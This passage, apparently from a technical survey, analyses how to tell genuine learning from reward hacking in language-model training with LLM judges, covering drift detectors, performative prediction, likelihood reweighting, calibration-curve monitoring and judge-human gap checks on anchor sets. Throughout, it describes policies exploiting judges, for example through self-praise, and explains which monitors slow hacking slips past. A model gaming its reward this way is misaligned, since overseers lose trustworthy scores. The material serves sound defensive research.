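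Language-model judges can produce similar pairs of runs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model on medical questions with a weak judge and with a strong one, with all other settings the same. The training judge's score rose until about the last checkpoint in both runs. A panel of three stronger judges confirmed the gains made with the strong judge, but the panel's scores for the weak-judge run levelled off. The two training-score streams were not identical, so the pair illustrates, but does not prove, that learning and reward hacking can look the same in the scores.

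### Information that breaks the tie

Labels on the policy's current outputs would separate the two runs. With a pass/fail judge, a fifth of the accepted outputs in run B are wrong, and none in run A are. A reviewer who checks 14 randomly chosen accepted outputs from run B will find at least one error with probability $1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 0.96$. Real judges make some errors from the start of training, so the reviewer usually has to estimate how much judge error has grown since then, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests.

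The labels must measure quality itself, because another grader using the same rubric may miss what the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

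Other data from training can help tell learning from reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in all four main runs. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients instead.

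The theorem by Moya and colleagues covers training records that include probabilities and gradients, but it rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible way of dividing accepted outputs into right and wrong ones. It therefore doesn't rule out either method, because a method can still succeed by adding an assumption, such as that hacked outputs leave a particular trace in the gradients. Similarly, a person who reads the outputs and knows that self-praise adds no quality is using knowledge that the training record doesn't contain.

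### Speed, variance and bimodality

A sudden jump, a wider spread or two clusters in the scores can reveal reward hacking only to the extent that hacked and healthy runs produce different score streams. The total variation distance measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions of streams assign to the same event. No test's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.2, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects at most 25 percent of hacked runs.

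With a pass/fail judge, the pass rate fully determines the distribution of a single score, so variance and bimodality provide no further information. A graded scale could reveal more, but honest learning can also produce two clusters. Suppose ordinary outputs score about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In run A, a quarter of the outputs use a better method, which raises their quality by 0.40. In run B, a quarter include self-praise, which lowers their quality by 0.08 and makes the judge overrate them by 0.48. Both runs end with three quarters of the scores near 0.50, a quarter near 0.90, and 13 times the original variance. The rlwatch variance rule would issue a critical alert in both runs.

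A more sensitive chart still can't tell learning from reward hacking. The method in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) typically detects increases in variance 1.2 to 1.5 times faster than an earlier adaptive chart and, unlike that chart, also detects decreases. But it would detect the wider spread sooner in both runs.

Speed is also an unreliable way to tell learning from reward hacking. In most of the runs in which Wang and colleagues reproduced reward hacking, the shortcut spread rapidly within 100 steps of onset. But when the judge favoured a particular output format, the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring outputs, and genuine learning can easily be faster than that.

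Hacking also does not begin at a predictable time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hacked the reward. Runs of the same recipe with different random seeds reached onset at different steps. Even predictions of the median onset of five runs, made from five other runs of the same recipe, were off by an average of 24 percent.

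A pattern in the scores, such as a sudden jump, is informative when labelled runs of the same recipe show that it is common in hacked runs and rare in healthy ones. Suppose a tenth of runs are hacked, and a jump of 0.05 within five steps occurs in 60 percent of hacked runs and 5 percent of healthy ones. A jump then raises the probability of hacking from 10 to 57 percent, which is a good reason to read some outputs. These rates may no longer hold if the recipe, the judge or the exploit changes. Scores can also reveal hacking when honest work could not have earned them, as when the judge passes answers to a problem that has no solution. In that case, the monitor relies on more than scores, because the engineer already knows the quality of the answers.

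*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a detector that computes ten features of an episode's rewards, including their variance, skewness, trend and number of sudden changes, and raises an alarm if the combination is unusual. On video games, simulated robots and other small tasks, this detector and five others together had a precision of 78 percent and a recall of 82 percent. But two of the others compared the reward with the true objective, so these figures don't show how well score features work by themselves.

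### Detectors during a training run

Suppose the score climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 at a constant rate over 250 steps and then stays level. Each step has 256 scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The step averages have a standard deviation of 0.02. CUSUM uses this as its unit, so the score climbs 0.02 units per step. The table shows how each detector responds if we ignore noise. The entries are the same for run A and run B.

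| Detector | During the climb | After the score levels off |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, fixed baseline, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | Alarm at step 47 | Statistic keeps growing |
| CUSUM for falling scores | Silent | Silent |
| DDM with 1 minus the score as the error | Silent | Silent |
| CUSUM against the previous 20 steps | Silent | Silent |
| ADWIN on single scores, $\delta = 0.002$ | First alarm near step 90, then many more | Soon silent |
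| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, first 20 steps against latest 20 | Rejects from about step 54 | Keeps rejecting |

The fixed-baseline CUSUM adds $0.02t - 0.5$ at step $t$, so the statistic stays at zero until step 25. After $n$ more steps it equals $0.01\,n(n+1)$, which first exceeds 5 at $n = 22$, or step 47. For a climb of $g$ units per step, the alarm comes near

$$t \approx \frac{k}{g} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}.$$

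Noise tends to trigger the alarm earlier, because the reset at zero cuts off only the low paths. Even without noise, a run of 100 steps avoids an alarm only if the score gains less than about 0.016 in total. This chart therefore raises an alarm on practically every successful run, and the absence of an alarm mainly means that the policy has learned little. Raising the threshold is a poor solution because it slows detection. When the score rises by 0.02 units per step, the statistic reaches 57 by step 100, and with a threshold of 57 the chart would need 114 steps to detect a one-unit jump from a flat baseline.

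A chart for falling scores, used alone, misses reward hacking because the chart's sum stays at zero while the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge. It may also miss a later drop. If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.52, it is still above the baseline of 0.50, so the sum doesn't grow.

DDM also raises no alarm, because hacking lowers the apparent error rate (1 minus the score). In run B, this rate falls towards 0.40, while the error rate measured by human labels rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

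A moving baseline avoids the constant alarms but also adapts to scores raised by hacking. When a CUSUM compares each step's score with the average of the previous 20, the difference during the climb is only 0.21 units, below the allowance of 0.5, so the statistic has no upward trend. From about step 90, ADWIN drops old scores about as fast as new ones arrive. Once the score levels off, the window soon contains mostly scores near 0.60, and this level becomes the new baseline whether the policy has learned or is hacking.

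*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a simulation of five language-model agents that exchanged answers and updated their memories. Control limits fixed after an initial period produced repeated alarms as the agents learned. Moving limits, based on the latest 200 steps, avoided most of these alarms. Helm and colleagues then had one agent replace some of its answers with a useless phrase. The moving limits detected this when the replacements became frequent within 10 steps, but mostly missed it when the increase took 800 steps.

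They prove that after a lasting shift, a moving-window chart's alarm probability returns to its false-alarm level once the window contains only post-shift data. The proof assumes independent observations, which their own simulation didn't produce. They conjecture that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate learning and still detect every slow attack. The same problem can arise in run B without an attacker if the exploit spreads slowly.

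Two-sample tests with a fixed baseline reject soon after the policy begins to improve. In the table, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has at least an even chance of rejecting by step 54, when the averages of its two windows differ by less than 0.014. Larger windows make the test more sensitive to such harmless differences.

### Valid alarms with the wrong meaning

None of these alarms is a statistical error, because the score distribution has changed. Xie calls a procedure valid if its guarantees keep their stated interpretation under the actual conditions of use. A test can be valid in this sense without showing whether the change came from learning or reward hacking.

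The bets in a betting test stay fair when the policy adapts to earlier verdicts, as long as the expected pass rate doesn't rise above the baseline. This makes betting tests more suitable for training than tests that require independence. But successful learning raises the expected pass rate, which makes the null hypothesis false. The limit on false alarms applies only under that hypothesis, so it no longer limits how often the test raises an alarm.

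Suppose the pass rate climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 over 250 steps, with 32 prompts per step and one verdict per prompt. With the bet from the previous section, wealth falls on average until the pass rate reaches 0.55 near step 126. If we ignore noise, an e-detector that keeps only the richest bettor and has a threshold of 10,000 raises an alarm near step 185. That alarm is a valid rejection in both runs, but the engineer can't tell from it whether to stop training. Conformal martingales have the same limitation, because any update that changes the score distribution makes their null hypothesis false too.

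The hypothesis that matters is that judge error has not risen. With $Y_t$ as the human label for output $t$ and $g_0$ as the average judge error at the start, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_t - Y_t \mid \text{past}] \le g_0.$$

A bettor can bet against this hypothesis in the usual way, but only on outputs that have labels. The hypothesis of no change in the scores does have a clear meaning when the policy can't affect them, such as when the judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of outputs.

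### Dependence, prompt mix and exploration

Training also breaks assumptions that affect the false-alarm rate, such as the assumption that the correlation between steps is known. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) sets a separate threshold for each strength of correlation and gets average run lengths close to their targets. In training, the engineer has to estimate the correlation from a short baseline, and it may change later. A steady climb also looks like correlation in a short sample, and modeling it as ordinary correlation can hide the drift.

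The shape of the score distribution changes too. A CUSUM designed for normal data can have a very different average run length on other data, so *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) estimates the control limits by resampling instead. Resampling from the baseline corrects for the baseline's shape but not for the shape 200 steps later, when many scores may have reached the top of the scale.

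A change in the prompt mix can completely hide the rise in scores in run A or run B. If hard prompts score 0.50 lower than easy ones and their share grows from 30 to 50 percent, the mean score falls by 0.10, which cancels the whole rise in either run and leaves a flat stream. Prompt order can also affect how much hacking occurs. Deng and colleagues found that moving from easy to hard prompts made hacking worse, while a better order of the same problems let training continue 96.6 percent longer before hacking became dominant. A schedule that starts with easy prompts can therefore encourage hacking and hide the resulting rise in scores.

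Exploration, meaning how widely the policy samples different outputs, may also change during a run. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier with more outputs per prompt. The number of outputs per prompt also affects the noise in the average score at each step. Suppose an engineer switches from 32 prompts with 8 outputs each to 16 prompts with 16 outputs each, so a step still has 256 scores. If two scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the step average rises by 37 percent. A CUSUM that still uses the old standard deviation, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, then has an average run length of about 108 steps between false alarms instead of 938. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the policy choose its most probable words more often, can change the mean and spread of the scores without any update to the policy.

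## Adapting the tests to drift that the monitored system causes

Most of the detectors described so far come from settings where the monitored system doesn't influence its own data. For example, a factory's measurements don't depend on the control chart that tracks them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the field of that name, which studies models that influence their own data. An engineer could try to adapt a monitor to drift that the model causes in one of four ways: subtracting a forecast, intervening on the rewards, conditioning on the score, or reweighting the baseline.

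### Data that depend on the model

Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that arise when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data on which the predictions are tested.

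Suppose a lender predicts its borrowers' default rate $\theta$ and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest causes more defaults, so the actual rate is $0.10 + 0.5\,\theta$. If the lender first predicts 0 percent, it observes 10 percent. It then predicts 10 percent and observes 15 percent, and its predictions get closer to 20 percent with every round. At 20 percent the prediction matches the outcome, and retraining no longer changes the model. *Performative Prediction* calls such a model performatively stable.

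A stable model need not be performatively optimal, which means having the lowest possible performative risk. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and each outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the lender's performative risk at prediction $\theta$ is $0.10 + 0.30\,\theta$. This is 0.16 at the stable prediction and 0.10 at a prediction of zero. The zero prediction is wrong, but it keeps interest low and so prevents some defaults. A drift detector would not raise an alarm at the stable prediction because the data have stopped changing.

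*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model's parameters, and that it can fail to if any of these conditions is missing. For example, if each extra percentage point in the lender's prediction raised defaults by more than a percentage point, the predictions would climb to 100 percent. The loss of a large network isn't convex in its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

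In policy training, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the policy's outputs. If the loss is the negative of the judge's score, performative risk is the negative of the mean score. A frozen judge gives a particular output the same score whatever $\theta$ is, so an update can raise the mean score only by changing which outputs the policy produces. Training therefore works by causing drift, and a monitor can't treat that drift as a disturbance to remove. Quality does not appear in this loss, so a policy can be optimal by the judge's score and still produce poor outputs.

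### Subtracting a forecast

A CUSUM with a fixed baseline raises an alarm on almost every successful run because it compares each step with the start of training. An engineer can instead forecast the learning curve and monitor the residuals, which are the actual step averages minus the forecast. A simple way to forecast is to fit a straight line to the last 20 step averages and extend it by one step. The residuals then stay centred on zero during a steady climb, however long it lasts.

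This works well for sudden changes. Suppose the step average has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a new judge version raises all scores by 0.05, or 2.5 standard deviations. Ignoring noise, the first four residuals are 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 standard deviations, falling as the higher scores enter the fitted line. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the alarm comes at the fourth step.

Slow hacking becomes part of the forecast. If hacking adds $g$ units per step to the climb, the fitted line takes about 20 steps to match the new slope. During that time the residuals peak at about $3.4g$ and sum to $38.5g$. They then return to zero, even if hacking continues for another 200 steps. The table shows the result for hacking that raises the mean score by 0.10 at different speeds, again ignoring noise.

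| Score added per step | Steps to add 0.10 | Largest residual, in units | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 250 | 0.07 | None |
| 0.002 | 50 | 0.34 | None |
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.84 | None |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.68 | Step 7 |

At the two slowest speeds, the residuals never exceed the allowance of 0.5. Hacking also leaves no residual if judge error starts to rise just as fast as learning slows down, because the score keeps climbing along the same line. A longer fitting window takes more time to absorb hacking, but it forecasts badly when healthy learning levels off.

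Self-caused drift is also hard to forecast because it changes direction when the model changes. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) trained a network on the first two versions of a simulated credit dataset to classify later versions despite the drift. Its accuracy began at 76 percent. By the fifth round it was 72 percent if the model causing the drift had stayed fixed, and 64 percent if that model had been retrained every round. The standard deviation across ten repetitions rose from 0.2 to 8.6 percentage points. The retrained case is the relevant one for a policy in training, which changes at every step.

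Hacking during a run can't affect a forecast made before it. Suppose human labels showed that five earlier runs of the same recipe were healthy, and their final mean scores had a standard deviation of 0.03. If final scores are normally distributed, a new run must beat the average of those five by about 0.07 to justify an alarm at the 5 percent level. This method detects only hacking that raises the score more than honest learning does, so it would miss run B from the previous section, whose score is no higher than that of the healthy run A.

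Deng and colleagues use a simulator to predict, before training starts, when hacking itself will begin. An engineer can use this prediction to decide when to collect labels, but it does not show whether a given rise in the score reflects real improvement. An engineer could also test a score forecast on the six controlled runs for which Wang and colleagues determined a reference onset of hacking, to measure how much of the rise caused by hacking the forecast counts as expected.

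### Intervening on the rewards

An experiment can show whether a model causes the drift in its data, which passive observation cannot. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed one for classifiers, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It tests for feedback loops in which a prediction makes similar cases more or less common. For example, a lender that approves a certain kind of applicant may then attract more of them.

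The method temporarily replaces the classifier's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. In the basic version, one feature ranges from −1 to 1. During the first trial, cases with a positive value get the prediction 1 and those with a negative value get 0. The two predictions then swap with each new trial. For each class and trial, the method calculates how the density of correctly predicted cases changed between the first and last cases, then does the same for wrongly predicted ones. If the predictions have no influence, the two sets of changes should be similar. A Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, checks whether they differ.

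The standard experiments used 100,000 cases, trials of 1,000, windows of 100 at each end of a trial, and a significance level of 1 percent. When there was no self-caused drift, the method still reported it in 0 to 20 percent of repetitions, depending on the experiment. This rate is often far above the nominal 1 percent, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider it low. In one set of simulations, where only one of the two classes responded to predictions, the detection rate was 10 percent at the weakest influence, 72 percent at ten times that strength, and 94 percent at a hundred times.

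Drift from other sources caused few extra false detections, although sudden changes that occurred more often than the trials made feedback harder to detect. The method also failed completely on a credit card dataset in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent. These experiments used only simulated feedback, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset in which the monitored system was confirmed to have caused drift.

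CheckerBoard runs a single test after all 100,000 cases, so it is not an online monitor. It also has to start early. When a classifier with a fixed threshold handled a quarter of the cases, detection already dropped noticeably, because that classifier soon pushed the data into a stable state. With the same classifier, ADWIN detected all but the weakest drift more reliably than CheckerBoard, but ADWIN can't show what caused the drift.

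In a training loop, the reward takes the place of the prediction, and the frequency of some kind of output takes the place of the density of cases. To test self-praise, an engineer would reward it for one block of steps, penalize it for the next, and check whether its frequency rises and falls with the reward. The policy would then be training on deliberately wrong rewards for much of the test. With one pair of values per block, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test needs at least five blocks to reach the 1 percent level, even if the results separate perfectly. Five blocks of 20 steps would take up a whole 100-step run. Each block also starts from the policy that the previous block produced, so the effects of the wrong rewards carry over.

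The result would be of little use anyway, because we already know that rewards change what a policy produces. The open question is whether the judge rewards something that adds no quality. An engineer can investigate this without changing the training run by removing the self-praise from 100 outputs and having the judge score both versions. In the earlier example, removing it would lower the scores by 0.5 on average. The engineer must already suspect what the policy is exploiting, and a person must still decide whether self-praise adds quality.

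Random assignment is an alternative to alternating blocks. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and test whether the outcomes differ between the groups. If the outcome occurs at rates $r_0$ and $r_1$ in the two groups, they estimate that a chi-square test at the 5 percent level needs

$$N = 3.84\,\frac{2(r_0+r_1) - (r_0+r_1)^2}{2(r_0-r_1)^2}$$

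cases per group. Rates of 50 and 60 percent require 190 cases per group, while 50 and 52 percent require about 4,800. These are minimum figures. At this sample size, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test detects it about half of the time. A 90 percent chance of detection takes about 2.7 times as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect within the available budget.

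Randomizing rewards within one training run would invalidate this test. All outputs in a batch update the same network, so changing the reward for one prompt also affects the policy's answers to every other prompt. The engineer would have to train separate copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, with several copies for each reward condition to distinguish the reward's effect from chance differences between runs.

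### Conditioning on the score

Hospitals often can't experiment in this way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes giving some patients standard care regardless of the model's prediction, but notes that this is difficult for models that predict readmission or death. Other methods therefore use data the model has already influenced and monitor a conditional measure instead of overall performance.

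*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for models that predict a patient's risk under standard care, such as a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If clinicians give antibiotics to the patients with the highest predicted risk, nobody learns what would have happened to those patients without treatment. The untreated patients are mostly low-risk, and the model's overall error rate on them changes whenever clinicians' trust in the system changes. A chart of that error rate can therefore raise an alarm even though the model is as accurate as before.

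Feng and colleagues instead monitor the calibration curve, which gives the actual frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk. They prove that, under either of two conditions, a monitor can use only the untreated patients and ignore the model's influence.

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This holds if clinicians decide on the basis of the predicted risk alone.
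- Time-constant selection bias: untreated patients may differ from all patients with the same predicted risk, but the size of that difference doesn't change over time. It then cancels out when the monitor compares two periods.

In training, the judge's score replaces the predicted risk, a human label $Y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) replaces the patient's outcome, and the choice of which outputs to label replaces the choice of whom to treat. The monitor tracks the share of good outputs at each score. Conditional exchangeability holds by design if the engineer picks outputs for labelling at random, either overall or within each score level, but it fails if reviewers pick outputs that look odd.

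Suppose 91 percent of all passing outputs are good, but only 80 percent of those that reviewers pick to label are good. If the gap stays at 11 percentage points, a 10-point drop among the labelled outputs still means a 10-point drop overall. But if reviewers become more suspicious during the run, the share of labelled outputs that are good falls even if the policy hasn't changed.

Conditioning on the score is well suited to detecting reward hacking. If the share of good outputs increases with the score and this relationship stays fixed, a policy that shifts towards higher scores must produce a larger share of good outputs overall. So if scores shift upwards and quality does not improve, the share of good outputs must have fallen at some scores.

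In the earlier example of a pass/fail judge that overrates self-praise, hacking lowered the share of good answers among passes from 91 to 62.5 percent. A CUSUM designed for that drop, with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 labels, detects it after about 23 labelled passes. Learning that improves the answers without hacking moves the statistic the other way and doesn't trigger an alarm.

Feng and colleagues' chart also works when the judge gives graded scores. Let $Z_i = (1, S_i)$ contain a constant and the judge's score for output $i$. A logistic regression on earlier labels predicts the probability $\hat p_i$ that the output is good. The chart sums the prediction errors from every possible change time and takes the largest result:

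$$C_t = \max_{t'\le t}\ \Big\lVert \sum_{i=t'}^{t} (Y_i - \hat p_i)\,Z_i \Big\rVert .$$

The term $(Y_i - \hat p_i)Z_i$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a shift in the curve, which statisticians call the score. The word "score" in score-based CUSUM, Feng and colleagues' name for the chart, refers to this gradient and not to judge scores. Because the chart uses the norm, it responds to both rises and falls, so an engineer looking for hacking would have to keep only the falls.

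The procedure resets the control limit at each time using the data. It keeps the observed scores, simulates many sets of labels under the hypothesis of no change, and sets the limit so that the share of simulated charts that have crossed it matches a planned false-alarm budget. This is useful in training because the noise in good/bad labels, like that in pass/fail scores, changes with the share of good outputs. The limits adjust as the policy moves from one score range to the other.

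In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a naive chart of the misclassification rate had far more false alarms after clinicians' trust increased. The score-based CUSUM stayed near the target, except with small baseline samples, where it also exceeded it. Feng and colleagues also tried a chart that weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability of remaining untreated. When trust was high, this chart detected none of the real changes, even with the true probabilities, because almost no high-risk patients remained untreated and their risk had changed most. High trust also delayed detection by the score-based CUSUM. The equivalent mistake in training would be to label mostly low-scoring outputs, since hacked outputs tend to score high.

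When Feng and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption that selection bias stays constant over time, the share of changes detected fell by up to 30 percent. Gradual changes took longer to detect than sudden ones. One reason may be that the procedure keeps re-estimating the baseline curve from all earlier data, so the baseline absorbs part of a slow change. For slow hacking, it would be safer to estimate the curve once from labels collected early in the run and to include the uncertainty of that estimate in the limits.

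They also applied the chart to records of 2,434 surgical patients from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on data up to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the model unchanged and limited false alarms to 20 percent, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. When they retrained the model every ten patients and began monitoring in October 2020, the chart raised no alarm. The model's ability to rank patients by risk rose from 0.54 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

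This is modest evidence that the chart works outside simulations. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, its mix of patients had shifted, and some patients had been exposed to the virus, so nobody knows which change caused the alarm or whether the date was right. Feng and colleagues also had to assume conditional exchangeability. The comparison between the unchanged and the retrained model is less direct because the two monitoring periods began ten months apart.

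A switch to harder prompts can also lower the curve. Barboza and colleagues classify this as confounder drift, a change in a variable that affects both of the quantities being compared. Feng and colleagues' method allows extra conditioning variables, so an engineer can track a separate curve for each type of prompt. Every version of the method needs a continuing supply of human labels. How quickly the monitor detects drift depends on how well it can estimate the judge-human gap from a small number of labels.

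### Reweighting by likelihood ratios

Ordinary conformal martingales test whether new observations differ from earlier ones, so they react to every change in the distribution. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) adapts them to ignore changes that the engineer has anticipated. Suppose a hospital's patients become younger, while the relation between age and illness stays the same. If young patients are now twice as common as in the baseline, each young baseline patient can count double. The test then compares new patients with a baseline that has the same mix of ages.

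The weights enter through the p-value. With $a_i$ as the strangeness of observation $i$, the weighted version is

$$p_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big[\mathbf{1}\{a_i > a_n\} + U\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a_n\}\Big],$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are proportional to the density ratio, the density of an input under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Equal weights give back the ordinary p-value. The null hypothesis is that the relation between input and label has not changed and that the density ratio is correct. If it holds, Ville's inequality limits false alarms as it does for ordinary martingales.

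Prinster and colleagues estimated the density ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. On medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs, ordinary martingales raised unnecessary alarms, but weighted ones did not. On three datasets where the relation between input and label did change, the weighted version detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas at the same false-alarm limit. A second martingale that monitors only the inputs helps identify the type of change, because an alarm from the weighted martingale alone points to a change in the relation.

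In policy training, the engineer doesn't need to estimate the ratio, because they can calculate it by running the baseline outputs through the current policy. If $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $\pi_t$ is the current one, the weight for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$.

Under a frozen judge, however, this exact correction removes the change that the monitor is supposed to detect. For each prompt,

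$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,S(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[S(y)\big].$$

The reweighted baseline has the same score distribution as the current policy, and therefore the same mean. In the pass/fail example, good answers stayed at 50 percent of outputs, while bad answers without self-praise fell from 45 to 20 percent and bad answers with self-praise rose from 5 to 30 percent. The weights for the three groups are therefore 1, 0.44 and 6, and the reweighted pass rate is $0.50 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 6 = 0.80$, the same as the rate after hacking. The null hypothesis is true in every run with a frozen judge, whether the policy is learning or hacking, so no bet against it has a positive expected gain.

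After full reweighting, a change in the judge is the only one of the three causes that can still move the score. Full reweighting can therefore help detect judge changes, but having the judge rescore a fixed set of outputs also detects them and needs no weights. An engineer could also reweight only for changes known to be harmless, such as a new mix of prompt types. The test would then respond to all other changes in the outputs, including genuine learning.

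Reweighting is more promising when the baseline outputs have human labels. The same equation holds with judge error in place of the score. In the example, bad answers with self-praise have a judge error of 1 and all other answers have an error of 0. The average error is therefore 0.05 in the baseline and $0.05 \times 6 = 0.30$ after reweighting. Reweighting thus gives the correct value for the hacked policy without new labels.

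Reweighting the baseline outputs works only while the current policy stays close to the baseline policy. When a few outputs have very large weights, the average depends almost entirely on them. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted outputs that would give about the same precision. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the ratio of the effective sample size to the actual sample size is $e^{-2K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in nats (natural-log units). The table applies this formula to a baseline of 5,120 outputs, or 20 steps of 256.

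| Divergence in nats | Effective share | Effective outputs out of 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 4,192 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 1,884 |
| 1 | 14% | 693 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 94 |
| 5 | 0.0045% | Below 1 |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | Below 1 |

At 10 nats, only about two parts in a billion remain. When the value is below 1, a single output would typically dominate the average, so the estimate is worthless. Long outputs reach this point quickly because the divergence adds up over tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Capping the largest weights stabilizes the estimate but biases it towards the old policy, which hides part of the drift.

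The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the distribution of the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones, though it may depend on which observations they were. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a corrected version of their paper, after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. Training usually violates it, because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the same batches in a different order would generally lead to a different policy.

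Weights also can't represent an exploit that is missing from the labelled baseline sample. If self-praise occurs in one of 10,000 baseline outputs, a labelled sample of 500 of them has a 5 percent chance of including it. If the sample doesn't include it, the reweighted estimate of judge error leaves out self-praise, even after the policy starts using it in every answer.

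## Monitoring the gap between judge scores and human labels

An engineer can catch an exploit that is absent from the labelled baseline only with human labels for the policy's current outputs. The judge-human gap on fresh outputs is the average difference between the judge's scores and those labels. An engineer can also measure the gap on an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge scores repeatedly. Anchors are cheaper because people label them only once, but they can't reveal reward hacking.

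### What moves each gap

As before, let $e$ be the judge error for each output before a change and $e'$ the judge error after it. The two gaps change by

$$\Delta_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{anchor}}[e'-e], \qquad \Delta_{\text{fresh}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e'-e] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e]\big).$$

Only a change in the judge can move the anchor gap, because the anchor outputs and their labels stay the same. The fresh gap also changes when the policy moves towards outputs that the judge overrates. The table adds both gaps to the example from the first section, in which three different causes raise the mean score from 0.65 to 0.70.

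| What happened | Mean score | Anchor gap | Fresh gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Policy improves | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Judge changes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Policy moves to overrated outputs | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An anchor monitor therefore raises no alarm while a policy exploits a frozen judge. If the share of outputs containing self-praise rose from 10% to 100%, the gap between judge scores and human labels would rise from 0.05 to 0.50 on fresh outputs but stay at 0.05 on the anchor set. Adding self-praising outputs to the anchor set would not help, because the judge would overrate them by the same amount each time it scored them.

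Anchors can also miss a change in the judge. If a new judge version overrates a style that the current policy uses but no anchor has, the anchor gap doesn't move. An anchor monitor that raises no alarm shows that the judge still scores old outputs as it used to, but not that it scores new ones the same way.

The fresh gap can fall when an honest policy writes fewer of the bad answers that the judge overrates, and it can rise when prompts become harder. Training can also still be helping when the gap rises. If the judge score rises by 0.10 and the gap by 0.04, quality has improved by 0.06. An engineer should therefore track estimated quality alongside the gap.

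### Li's anchor test

The most detailed test of an anchor monitor so far is in Li's June 2026 preprint. A cheap judge scores every response from a deployed product, a stronger judge scores a sample of them, and the main monitor raises an alarm when the stronger judge's scores fall. Such an alarm could mean that the product has become worse or that the stronger judge has become stricter, and the anchors are there to distinguish the two.

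After every fifth response, the strong judge scores one anchor, drawn at random. With the judge's score $S_i$ and the human label $Y_i$ both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

$$u_i = \frac{S_i - Y_i + 1}{2},$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 for an anchor with a label of 0.50 gives 0.625, and perfect agreement gives 0.5. The baseline $u_0$ is the average over the whole anchor set at the start. A judge that was always too generous therefore causes no alarm unless its generosity changes.

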